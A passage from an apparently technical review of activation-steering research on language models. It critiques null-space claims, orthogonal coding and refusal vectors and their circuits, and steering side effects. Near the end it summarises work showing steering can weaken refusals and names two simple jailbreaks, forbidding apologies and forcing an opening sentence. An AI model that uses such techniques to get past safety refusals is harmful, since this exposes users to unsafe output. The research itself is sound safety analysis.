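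Using 50 random directions gives a more precise average, but the test still samples the same kind of direction. This matters for side effects. Suppose some direction makes the model refuse more requests. A random vector will have only a tiny component along it, for the same reason that it has only a tiny component along g. So if v + v⊥ had the same refusal rate as v, we would learn little about vectors like (1, 0, 1, 0), whose extra component lies along a direction that affects refusals. Random sampling will almost never find such a component, even though it may be easy to find deliberately. Random directions are much better suited to being a control, which is how Ong and colleagues use them in their work on side effects.

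The comparison with principal-component vectors in the April version avoids this weakness. Both vectors in each comparison come from data about the trait, and they point in different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32 (angles of 123 to 71 degrees). If two such vectors raised formality equally, that would be much better evidence that different vectors can have the same behavioural effect.

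But the score would have to rise above the unsteered score, and the negative cosines make this check especially important. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, since the method finds a line and someone has to decide which end is the formal one. A vector at 123 degrees to v points partly backwards along v. It could still increase formality through its other components, but it could also be pointing the wrong way. In that case, a score equal to v's would mean that the score isn't responding to either vector.

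### The logit test

In an appendix, Venkatesh and Kurapath test the null-space claim more directly by comparing logits. Here the random vector they add has the same length as v, so its relative size is known. They measure the distance between two sets of next-token logits by squaring the difference for each token, adding up the squares and taking the square root.

If v⊥ lay in the null space, adding it would leave the logits unchanged to first order. But the Qwen distances given earlier are almost equal, at 43.73 for steering with the formality vector and 40.93 for the random addition.

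The paper nevertheless treats the test as evidence of equivalence, on the basis of the ratio

R = distance from v to v + v⊥ ÷ distance from v to v_rand

where each distance is between the logits under the two edits and v_rand is another random vector of the same length. All the reported ratios are below 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this to mean that orthogonal perturbations disturb the outputs less than random ones do.

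The numerator, however, measures the effect of adding the random vector to v, while the denominator measures the effect of replacing v with it. The distance in the denominator therefore includes both the loss of v's effect and the arrival of a new one. Since v⊥ is also effectively random, we would expect the denominator to be larger.

A short calculation, which the paper doesn't make, shows what to expect. Suppose the logits respond roughly linearly, and different vectors push them in unrelated directions. The numerator is then the effect of the random vector, and by Pythagoras' theorem the denominator is

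√(effect of v² + effect of random vector²)

If v and the random vectors all move the logits equally far, R is 1/√2, or 0.71, which is close to the April ratios for Qwen. With the measured distances for formality, the formula gives 40.93 / √(43.73² + 40.93²), or 0.68. The formula comes within 0.09 of all ten ratios in the April version, five for each model. So a ratio below 1 can occur without a null space or any special property of orthogonal directions. A direction in the null space would give a ratio of 0.

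Llama's ratios are lower than 0.71, and the same formula can explain why. Its ratio for formality in the February version was 0.49, which corresponds to a random vector moving the logits 56% as far as v does. Llama's logits seem to respond more strongly to the formality vector than to a random direction of equal length, as we would hope if the vector encodes formality, but the random direction still has a substantial effect. At the other extreme, Qwen's February ratio for humour was 0.90. If the approximation holds there, the random addition moved the logits about twice as far as the humour vector did.

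Large distances between logits don't always mean large changes in the text. Qwen's vocabulary contains about 150,000 tokens, so a total distance of 40.93 means a typical shift of about 0.1 per token, which changes a token's odds by around 10%. The effect may be even smaller, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the distance doesn't distinguish such a uniform shift from one that favours some tokens.

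The February figures for the most likely next token suggest a modest change. For Qwen and formality, the top token was the same under v and v + v⊥ 94% of the time. Across both models and all three traits, this agreement ranged from 81% to 96%, and the ten most likely tokens overlapped by 86–96%. Some of the difference is therefore real, because a uniform shift would not have changed any top token.

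We can't tell whether 94% is high without knowing how often the top token was the same with v and with no steering, and the February table doesn't include that figure. Steering with v also shifted Qwen's logits by only about 0.1 per token, so the agreement there may have been just as high. Small differences build up as the model writes. If each token independently had a 6% chance of differing, only about one answer in 22 would stay the same for 50 tokens, though the answers that differed might be equally formal.

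### Estimating the null space

In the April version, Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate the size of the null space. They run each model on 200 prompts and calculate the covariance of the activations, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. They count the directions with substantial variation to get a rank, and treat the rest as null.

This method measures where activations lie on ordinary prompts, when it should measure how later layers respond to an added vector. The example from Ostrow and colleagues showed that the two need not match.

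The sample size also guarantees that the method will find a large null space. Two hundred activations can span at most 200 dimensions, however many the model uses. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions and Qwen's have 2,048, so the method will classify at least 95.1% of Llama's dimensions and 90.2% of Qwen's as null, even if every direction strongly affects the logits.

The reported null fractions also appear to contain an arithmetical error. The paper defines the null fraction as 1 − rank/d, where d is the activation dimension. For the reported ranks of 57 and 139, this gives 98.6% for Llama and 93.2% for Qwen. The paper instead reports 94.3% and 86.1%, which match 1 − rank/1000. Both reported values are below the minimum possible with 200 prompts. An appendix also lists ranks from a layer a quarter of the way through the model, although the steering is applied halfway through.

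Correcting the formula would make the estimated null space larger, and so more favourable to the paper's thesis, but the estimate still wouldn't be relevant to the Jacobian. To test the Jacobian, one could push the activation a short distance in a given direction, run the remaining layers and measure how far the logits move. The logit test does something close to this with a longer push, and it shows that random directions are far from null.

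### Prompts from other settings

Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested whether the equivalence holds for other kinds of prompt. In the February version they used four sets: the standard prompts for each trait; prompts on medical, legal and creative topics; prompts for other genres, such as tweets and academic writing; and prompts about refusals and ethical dilemmas. With two models and three traits, that made 24 comparisons.

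The values of d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, with a mean of 0.35. All 24 were above the main test's threshold of 0.2, so equivalence failed in every case by that criterion. Venkatesh and Kurapath nevertheless conclude that the equivalence persists, calling the effects "predominantly small" and pointing out that most are below 0.5.

The failures don't follow the change of setting very closely. On the standard prompts, Llama's values were 0.30 for formality, 0.37 for politeness and 0.29 for humour, about 2.4 to 4.4 times the main-test values for the same traits in the table above. In the April version, too, a d of about 0.7 occurs on the standard prompts but not on the shifted ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.7 means the average score under one edit is higher than about 76% of the scores under the other, so few people would call the edits indistinguishable.

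These tests may have used fewer prompts, which would make d larger by chance. With only ten prompts per set, two identical edits would have an average d of about 0.36, almost exactly the February mean. But the section describing the test doesn't say how many prompts each set had, so we can't tell whether the 24 values reflect real differences between the edits or a small sample. Neither possibility supports the conclusion that the edits are equivalent in every setting.

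According to the paper, some settings partly constrain the vector but cannot remove the null space, because the null space depends on the model's weights and not on the prompts. The weights are fixed, but the Jacobian changes with the prompt, as the paper's own notation shows.

The design also limits what the experiments can show about side effects. According to the method description, Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted a new steering vector for each set of prompts and tested it on the same set. The experiments therefore don't show whether two edits that have the same effect on one set of prompts still match on another, which a user choosing between them needs to know.

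### What the results support

Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they studied only two models, one layer in each, and a handful of traits. In the February version, they also note that they didn't measure the null space directly, used no human judges, and didn't test whether extra assumptions would make the vectors identifiable. Their word-based scores seem to be a lenient test of equivalence, rather than the conservative one they describe, because a crude score misses differences that a finer one would catch.

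The scores support a modest version of the claim, that the exact steering vector v can't be recovered from the average formality of 100 answers, because adding a random direction to v changes that average by no more than chance would. The geometry already made this likely, and the experiments are consistent with it. The result holds even if v barely steers, although it is then less interesting.

The experiments don't support the stronger claim that the two edits have the same effect on the model's outputs. The logit measurements are evidence against it, at least when the added vector is as long as v. Proposition 1 may still be approximately true for particular directions that have little effect on the later layers. A random direction mixes these with directions that have a strong effect, so testing it can't show how many weak directions exist or whether the same ones are weak on every prompt.

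These experiments also did not measure side effects. They scored only the trait that each vector was meant to change, and used even the prompts about refusals to compare formality, politeness and humour. To find out whether edits with the same effect on the target behaviour can have different side effects, researchers need vectors that clearly steer that behaviour and point in different directions for a reason other than chance. They also need to measure a second behaviour.

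## Different vectors found by search, and what they do inside the model

A random direction hardly affects the steered behaviour, so adding random directions to a steering vector is a poor way to find a different vector with the same effect. In 2024, a researcher searched for alternatives deliberately, starting from a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba, respond in Python code. The search produced more than 800 vectors that also made the model write code, each orthogonal to the original and to all the others.

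The match in behaviour between these vectors is more convincing than the matches in the experiments with random additions, because these vectors clearly had an effect. The model normally refused the test prompt, but with any of these vectors it wrote a program instead.

### The search for coding vectors

The original vector came from MELBO, which searches for vectors of a fixed length that change the activations in a model's later layers as much as possible. The search has no target behaviour, so the researcher has to try each vector to see what it does. This one made the model write code.

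To find a second coding vector, the researcher added the original at layer 8, ran the model on a prompt, and recorded the layer-16 activations, averaged over the token positions. The researcher then replaced the original with a new vector and used gradient descent to adjust it so that the layer-16 average moved closer to the recorded one. After each step, the researcher removed any component of the new vector along the original or any vector found earlier, which kept all the vectors exactly at right angles to one another. Once the new vector had converged, the researcher repeated the search to find the next one.

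Activations in this model have 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 vectors can be orthogonal to one another. The search produced 1,558 before the remaining vectors shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python, and number 893 produced what looks like JavaScript. After that the model began to refuse again, and from around number 1,300 it mostly refused.

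The researcher also compared next-token probabilities under each new vector with those under the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence stayed close to zero until about vector 700, then swung between low and high values before settling at a high one. This comparison covers one position in one prompt, where the answer begins.

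We shouldn't read too much into the agreement inside the model, because the search was built to minimise the distance at layer 16. Still, it could have failed, and it succeeded hundreds of times. According to the researcher, the vectors also produced code on other kinds of prompt, although the published examples all come from the same one.

### Why the new vectors were longer

The original vector had a length of 7, while most of the new coding vectors had a length of about 20. When the researcher shortened some of the new vectors to 7, they stopped working and the model refused as usual.

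Geometry gives a reason to expect this. Suppose that the tendency to write code has a gradient g, so that to first order a vector's effect is its length times its cosine similarity with g, times the length of g. If several vectors are orthogonal to one another, the squares of their cosines with g can't add up to more than 1. Two perpendicular vectors, for example, can each be at 45 degrees to g, with a cosine of 0.71, and the squares are then 0.5 and 0.5. Turning one of them closer to g turns the other further away. If n orthogonal vectors share the alignment equally, each has a cosine of at most

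1/√n

For 800 vectors, that is 0.035. A few could do better, but only if others did worse.

A vector with such a small cosine has to be long to have much effect. If a vector of length 20 and cosine 0.035 pushes as far along g as the original did with a length of 7, the original had a cosine of about 0.10. Such a low cosine isn't surprising, since MELBO doesn't aim for code or any other particular behaviour. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine with g of about 0.022 in magnitude, with the wrong sign half the time. Each coding vector therefore needs to be only slightly better aligned with g than a random direction with the right sign.

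If this account is right, all 800 vectors make the model write code through the same direction, which makes up about 0.1% of each vector's squared length.

It is less obvious why the other 99.9% does so little damage. Part of the reason may be that many directions matter little to the output. In one researcher's experiments on GPT-2, an older model, steering in a completely random direction had much less effect than steering in a random direction drawn to vary in the same way as real activations. This fits with the weakly read directions that Fernando and Guitchounts measured. The search also rewarded vectors whose effects at layer 16 matched the original's, so it selected ones in which the rest of the vector had mostly faded or cancelled out by that layer on the prompt it used. Nothing in the procedure makes this happen on other prompts, so a long vector with a small useful part could have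 large side effects there, but the researcher who ran the search didn't test for any.

### What happens when the vectors are averaged

If only the component along g matters, as it does under the single-gradient account, then the average of 20 coding vectors should also be a coding vector, because it has the same component along g as a typical member of the group. But when the researcher added the average of the first 20, the model refused. Adding the average of the first two sometimes produced code, sometimes a refusal and sometimes a mixture.

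One commenter pointed out that averaging shortens orthogonal vectors. The average of n such vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, or about 4.5 for 20 vectors and 7 for eight. Individual vectors had already failed at a length of 7. The researcher then multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, and the rescaled averages produced code again.

This supports the idea that the vectors have something in common, but not the simple linear account, which predicts that the plain average should also have worked. The coding vectors seem to lie on a curved surface. Similarly, the average position of three cities on a globe is a point inside the globe, and we have to push it outwards to get back to the surface. The total length of the edit evidently matters, not just its component along one direction. Rescaling may be part of the reason, since a long added vector weakens the original activation,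 including whatever in it leads the model to refuse. The experiment doesn't test this guess.

The researcher proposed two explanations but was not satisfied with either. The first was that a model might keep several redundant directions for a common feature such as code, because it has to combine that feature with many others and can use whichever direction interferes least with the rest of the text. If so, common features should have more orthogonal vectors than rare ones. But the researcher doubted that redundancy would require 800 copies.

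The second explanation was that the vectors push activations into regions they never reach in ordinary use, which happens to make the model write code. The vectors' unusual length fits this, but the search had no penalty for length, so it may have produced long vectors where shorter ones would have worked. The vectors also worked on other prompts, which counts against the explanation. The researcher suggested letting the model write code without steering and checking whether any of the vectors are strongly present in its activations. A commenter suggested starting the search from a difference-in-means vector instead of a MELBO vector. If one true direction for code exists and the starting vector lies close to it, the search should find far fewer orthogonal alternatives.

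### One recipe converges, but on its own vector

People usually make steering vectors by collecting examples and applying a standard method, without searching for unusual alternatives. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that, with enough examples, the resulting vector stabilises. This master's thesis, which extends work by Braun and colleagues on prompt types, tested Llama 2 on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

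For each set of questions, Braun computed a difference-in-means vector from 500 pairs of activations and compared it with vectors from random subsets of those pairs. With 100 pairs, the cosine similarity to the full vector was above 0.9 for most of the 36 behaviours, and with 150 it was above 0.95. The behaviours that were easiest to steer converged fastest. Each subset's pairs are also in the full set, which inflates the similarity. By a rough calculation that isn't in the thesis, a cosine of 0.95 in this test corresponds to about 0.86 between two vectors from separate sets of 150 pairs, which is still close for vectors with 4,096 dimensions.

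More data removes sampling noise, but we still can't tell from it whether the method for making the vector was right. Braun's seven prompt types differ in whether they include an instruction, five worked examples, and the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour, each trained on 250 pairs, had cosine similarities from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86, depending on the two prompt types compared.

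The vectors differ partly because some prompts already contain the answer. With those prompts, the activation is recorded when the model is about to write whatever follows the answer, whereas with the others it is recorded when the model is about to choose one. The vectors reflect this difference in computation as well as the behaviour. Even among the prompts without an answer, the cosine similarities between vectors were only 0.32 to 0.44.

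Besides having similar average effects, the seven vectors tended to succeed on the same behaviours. For many pairs of types, the correlation between their effects across the 36 behaviours was above 0.8. When Braun compared effects on individual questions, the correlations were much more mixed. The vectors from prompts with five examples even had a negative correlation with several of the other types, so they worked, if anything, less well on the questions where those other vectors worked better.

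The vectors are therefore equivalent only in the weakest sense, and a researcher could learn this from the existing scores, without measuring a second behaviour.

### Three refusal vectors with interchangeable circuits

Vectors that point in different directions may still act on the model in the same way once later layers process them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) investigated this for refusal by tracing the effect of different vectors through the model.

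One study compared three methods of finding a steering vector on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, two small open models from Google and Meta. The first method was difference-in-means. The second trained the vector to make desired answers more probable, token by token, and the third trained it on pairs of answers to favour the desired one over the other. All three vectors were added at the same layer. Their cosine similarities to one another were between 0.10 and 0.42 (angles of 65 to 84 degrees). Each vector made the model refuse at least 97% of a set of harmless requests, nearly all of which it had answered without steering.

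To trace the effect, Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a network in which each connection runs from the output of one component, such as a layer's attention, to the input of a later one. They multiplied the difference between the steered and unsteered activations by a gradient to estimate how much of the change in the next token passes through each connection. The highest-scoring connections form a circuit.

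They then tested how much of the steering effect the circuit could produce alone, by steering the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. In Gemma, about 10% of the connections preserved 85% of the effect, the threshold they had set. The figure was 11% for Llama and 8% for Qwen 3 8B, where they tested only the difference-in-means vector. The connections outside the circuit had almost no effect by themselves.

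The circuits for the three vectors were nearly the same. When Cheng and colleagues compared a smaller circuit for one vector with a larger circuit for another, the larger one contained about 90% or more of the smaller. Unrelated circuits would overlap by about 14%, even at the largest sizes they compared. The circuits were also interchangeable. Steering with one vector through the circuit found for another kept most of the effect, whereas a random circuit twice the size kept less than 10%.

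Cheng and colleagues trained the second and third vectors partly on answers the model gave while being steered with the first. The three recipes are therefore not fully independent, and some of the similarity between the circuits may come from the shared data, which weakens the result a little. However, the shared data did not make the vectors themselves very similar.

### How different vectors can feed the same circuit

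The structure of attention suggests how this is possible. An attention head computes which earlier tokens to read from and what information to copy from them. When Cheng and colleagues steered the models while freezing the first part at its unsteered values, the vector lost only 8.83% of its effect on average. Freezing the second part removed 64%. Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing what information the heads copy rather than which tokens they read from.

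They also worked out the direct contribution of a steering vector to what a head copies. Since steering adds the same vector at every token position, this contribution has the same direction for every prompt, and only its size varies. This direction is that of the steering vector, with its entries rescaled, multiplied by a fixed matrix belonging to the head. The matrix compresses the stream into far fewer dimensions, so it maps many directions to zero. Two steering vectors that differ only in those directions make exactly the same direct contribution to what the head copies, though other components may still respond to the difference.

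To see what the heads receive, Cheng and colleagues converted these contributions into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. One head in layer 16 of Gemma gave high scores to synonyms of "forbidden" for all three vectors, even though one of the vectors produced only meaningless tokens when they converted it directly. For a head in layer 25, the top tokens related to harm for two of the vectors, but no such tokens appeared in the top 100 for the third.

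Cheng and colleagues also used the same gradients to find the least useful numbers in each vector and set them to zero. They could remove about 85% of the numbers for Gemma, 88% for Qwen and 96% for Llama while keeping most of the effect on refusals. When they kept just 9 of the 3,072 numbers in Llama's difference-in-means vector, they lost only about 5% of the effect on one test. The remaining numbers in the three vectors overlapped far more than they would by chance, so the recipes produce vectors that share a small part and differ in the rest. This helps explain the low cosine similarities, but it doesn't show that the sparse version is the model's own refusal vector.

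The dispensable numbers may do nothing, or they may cause side effects by changing other behaviours. We cannot tell which from the refusal rate.

### Whether a shared circuit means shared side effects

Two vectors that act through the same circuit probably share some side effects, but not necessarily all of them. Some follow from the target behaviour itself. For example, a model that refuses every request also fails every arithmetic problem, whichever vector made it refuse. Any component that takes its input from the shared part of the circuit may also respond similarly to both vectors.

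But a circuit is a list of connections, and one connection can carry different signals. Suppose a head passes two numbers to a later layer. Refusal depends on their sum, and the politeness of the answer depends only on the second number. One steering vector changes the numbers by (2, 0) and another by (0, 2). Both vectors use the same connection and have the same effect on refusal, but only the second vector changes politeness. The three vectors caused the head in layer 25 of Gemma to make different contributions, which suggests that such differences occur in real models.

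A more serious limitation is how Cheng and colleagues selected the connections. They scored each one by its effect on tokens where the steered and unsteered models disagreed, in answers where steering had switched the model between refusing and complying. A connection through which the vector affects arithmetic, but not refusal, would get a low score and be left out of the circuit. When they tested the circuit, they kept everything outside it at its unsteered value, so the tests could not detect side effects that travel along connections outside it. Three vectors could share the whole refusal circuit and still disturb different parts of the remaining 90% of the model.

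Cheng and colleagues note that they studied only refusal and steered at only one layer per model. Vectors added at different layers couldn't have identical circuits, because an edit at layer 15 can't change anything in layer 12.

### Vectors that change how a model refuses

A model can also refuse for different reasons, such as a dangerous request, a lack of information, or a question that makes no sense. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions, and questions that treat the model as a person.

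In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to orthogonal. The directions for safety and content rules formed one group, and those for missing abilities or missing information formed another. Yet steering along any of the 11 made the model refuse more. At the reported strength, it refused 92% to 100% of the harmful requests and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction.

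These figures have the same ceiling problem as the formality scores. Joad and colleagues also tried weaker steering and found the same trade-off between the two kinds of request, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect slightly more gradually. The direction for incomplete questions was a clear exception in Qwen-7B-Chat. It left refusal rates at about 50%, almost exactly the same as without steering, while nearly all the other directions raised them above 90%.

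The wording of the refusals differed between directions, as sample answers from Joad and colleagues show. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it wasn't human. The direction for incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion, and the directions from one safety dataset led to moral judgements or professional disclaimers. A classifier that records only whether the model refused would give all these answers the same label, but a customer asking about a delivery date will notice whether the model says it doesn't understand or suggests that the request is illegal.

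Joad and colleagues looked for the source of the common effect using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that break an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features, such as those for harmful requests or prohibited content, were active for many kinds of refusal, but more were active for only one or a few kinds. Steering with the ten most relevant features for each kind also raised refusals in the same general way, while random sets of features had a much weaker effect.

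This fits the cosines reasonably well. If each direction is the sum of a common part and an individual part, and the individual parts are mutually orthogonal, a cosine of 0.5 means the common part makes up half of each direction's squared length. The common part could then explain the similar refusal rates, and the individual parts the different wording.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled more carefully for prompt content. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contains a request for something the model can't know, such as the phone number of a person who doesn't exist, and a request for something it shouldn't provide, such as private details of a real person. The other two prompts are similar requests that it can answer. The difference between refused and answered prompts gives one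 direction for each reason to refuse.

Across six models, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they agreed most. Son and colleagues also report that the shared component of each direction has a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the component specific to one reason a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosines by trigonometry, so they aren't separate findings, but they show that two vectors can look very similar and still have specific parts about a third as long as the vectors themselves.

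A further test showed that the two kinds of refusal aren't interchangeable. Classifiers trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Classifiers trained on refusals for lack of knowledge recognised safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues conclude that earlier layers determine whether the model refuses and later layers determine the reason. If so, two edits could have the same effect on whether the model refuses but lead it to give the user different reasons.

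### Refusal directions with different costs

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent, as the researcher with the coding vectors had done for code. They looked for a cone, which is harder to find than a list of directions that each work separately. A cone is a set of orthogonal directions that each affect refusal and whose mixtures all affect it too, as long as no direction has a negative weight.

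Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and larger models tended to support more dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the mixtures had only a weak effect. Five is far fewer than 800, but the coding vectors could be as long as the search made them, while Wollschläger and colleagues scaled each direction to the length of the difference-in-means vector before adding it. By the 1/√n bound, five orthogonal vectors can each have a cosine of 0.45 with the same gradient, so they can have a substantial effect without extra length.

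Orthogonal directions are not necessarily independent. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction, then intervened on one of the two. In later layers, this also moved the activations away from the other direction. The directions are orthogonal at one layer, but later layers can mix them.

They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if intervening on either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged in every layer considered. They added a training penalty for violations and still found several directions that affected refusal, though each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several at once had a larger effect than intervening on one, which suggests that the directions act at least partly through different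 mechanisms.

The three vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared had interchangeable circuits, but they came from standard methods, which don't search for vectors that work differently. Wollschläger and colleagues did search for such vectors and found directions that barely affect each other. They didn't compare circuits, so these directions may still share many connections. Even so, the interchangeable circuits don't show that all vectors with the same effect on refusals share a mechanism.

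They also compared the side effects of two directions, the difference-in-means direction and a trained one. They intervened on each with a related edit rather than by adding a vector, and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. The two directions had broadly similar effects on refusals, but accuracy fell by an average of 5.6 points over seven models with the difference-in-means direction and 3.1 with the trained one. In Qwen 2.5 14B the falls were 7.5 and 2.9 points, while in the 3B version they were nearly equal, at 3.0 and 2.7.

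The gap is partly deliberate, because the second direction was trained with a penalty for changing the answers on harmless prompts. The two directions also didn't have exactly the same effect on refusals, so some of the difference in accuracy could come from how strongly each one acted.

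## How steering one behaviour changes others, and whether this can be predicted

Wollschläger and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy, but a vector could have many other side effects that an accuracy test can't detect, such as making the model wordier, ruder or less willing to admit doubt. Ong and colleagues checked for a much wider range of side effects by steering one behaviour at a time and scoring the answers for 67 behaviours. They then tried to predict the results without steering the model.

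### Scoring 67 behaviours

The behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include thoroughness, empathy, the use of analogies, and strictness in refusing requests. In each of three open models (Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B), Ong and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it near the middle of the model.

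They first checked that each vector changed its target behaviour in the intended direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath's February table did not include this check. Fifty-two vectors passed in each Gemma model, and 47 passed in Qwen. When a vector failed, its target behaviour stayed in the study as one that other vectors might affect.

Next, they found how strongly they could apply each vector before the text deteriorated. They let perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unsteered model, rise by at most 20%, and they also limited repetition. For each vector, they chose five evenly spaced strengths within these limits and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength. Across all the vectors, this made about 128,000 answers per model.

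Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer for every behaviour, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes over all the prompts. Suppose they steer thoroughness at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and the scores for giving examples are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 10, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 0.04, gives a side effect of 0.4 points. This is the change from the most negative strength to the most positive, so the change from the unsteered model to either end is about half as large.

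Ong and colleagues arrange the slopes in a table they call the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. When they built the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86, depending on the model. A second AI judge from a different model family ranked answers much as the first did, with a correlation of 0.93.

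The evidence that people would agree with the judges is weaker. One of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model. Only four of the 15 behaviours reached the level of agreement with the AI judge that the researchers had set in advance.

### How common side effects are

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect after correction for the large number of tests. On average, each vector changed about 22 other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 32 in Gemma-3-12B and 33 in Qwen. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The study could rarely detect effects below about 0.1 points, so many smaller ones may exist.

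Some side effects were far larger. In Gemma-3-4B, a vector for explaining policies raised the score for initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points. The number of side effects also varied a lot. In the same model, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the one for detecting harmful intent changed nine.

Adding any vector disturbs the model, so Ong and colleagues also tested random directions as a control. These moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The control used only six measurements and one random seed, but we would expect a tiny effect because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any behaviour's gradient.

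Random directions can still do harm if the added vector is large enough. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors 0.75 to 2 times as long as a typical activation. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt, counting incoherent answers as safe. A later version of the paper gives a range of 1% to 13%. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues most often stopped at 0.02 times the typical length. Even 7.5 times that is only 0.15, so the two results probably apply to different steering strengths.

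### Elaboration and terseness

A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in the matrix of side effects in all three models. Each steering vector has one number and each measured behaviour has another, and multiplying the two predicts the vector's effect on that behaviour. The behaviours lie on a scale, with initiative, giving examples and building up an explanation in steps at one end, and punchy writing and minimal answers at the other. A vector that pushes the model towards one end tends to raise all the behaviours there and lower those at the other.

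Ong and colleagues found little sign that longer answers simply got higher scores from the judge. Response length explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix, and the pattern remained when they adjusted the scores for length. When they scored unsteered answers on the same 67 measures, the largest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so overlap between the definitions of the behaviours doesn't explain the original pattern either.

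Anyone comparing two formality vectors should therefore check whether one makes the model elaborate more. That check would miss many other side effects, because about half of the significant effects lie mostly outside the main pattern. The pattern is also a poor guide to safety in the Gemma models. It accounts for 67% to 71% of the total squared size of their significant effects, but only 41% to 43% for four core safety behaviours.

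### Effects with opposite signs

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among pairs in which each vector significantly changes the other behaviour, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested these pairs, requiring both effects to be significant in their observed directions, and all 39 passed in Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of 90 in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

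A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, thoroughness has the gradient (1, −2), and disclosing uncertainty has the gradient (1, 1). To first order, at strength 1, two steering vectors have these effects:

| Steering vector | Change in thoroughness | Change in uncertainty disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), for thoroughness | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 1), for uncertainty disclosure | −1 | +2 |

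Each vector raises its own behaviour. The first also raises the second's behaviour, but the second lowers the first's. Their cosine similarity is 0.71. Like any symmetric measure, it gives one number for the pair, so it can't predict that one effect is a rise and the other a fall.

If each steering vector lay exactly along its own behaviour's gradient, the effect of steering A on B and the effect of steering B on A would have the same sign to first order, because both would depend on the dot product of the same two gradients. In each pair with opposite signs, at least one vector must therefore steer its behaviour without pointing along that behaviour's gradient. Several vectors can have the same target effect because they don't have to point along the gradient.

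### Cosine similarity as a predictor

Ong and colleagues tested how well similarity between vectors predicts side effects. They set aside one behaviour, fitted a line relating cosine similarity to side effects among the others, and used it to predict how steering the missing behaviour would affect the others and vice versa. They repeated this for every behaviour. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in side effects for Gemma-3-4B, 1% for Gemma-3-12B and 19% for Qwen.

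Ong and colleagues also tried variants, including whitening, which first rescales the activations to correct for their uneven variation. The best variant for each model explained 19% to 23%. Even these figures are slightly inflated, because they chose the best variant after seeing the results. Whitening helped with the Gemma models and hurt with Qwen, so someone without a cross-effect matrix wouldn't know which variant to use.

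Asymmetry explains only part of this failure. In an opposite-signed pair, a symmetric measure must get one sign wrong but can get the other right, so it could still predict 87% to 91% of the signs among the mutually significant pairs. A more basic problem is that cosine similarity compares two steering vectors, but a side effect depends on one vector and on how the model produces the other behaviour.

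### Overlap with a refusal direction

Vectors learned from harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, which especially concerns many people who steer models. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found this effect for vectors meant to make a model more compliant or to make it produce output in JSON format. A quick way to screen for this danger would be to compare each vector with a direction known to control refusals.

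The best case for this check comes from Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models with difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and gave them 100 harmful requests. They also repeated the requests using two simple jailbreaks (prompt changes designed to get round refusals). One forbade apologies and disclaimers, and the other told the model to begin with a given sentence. Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate of unsafe answers by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

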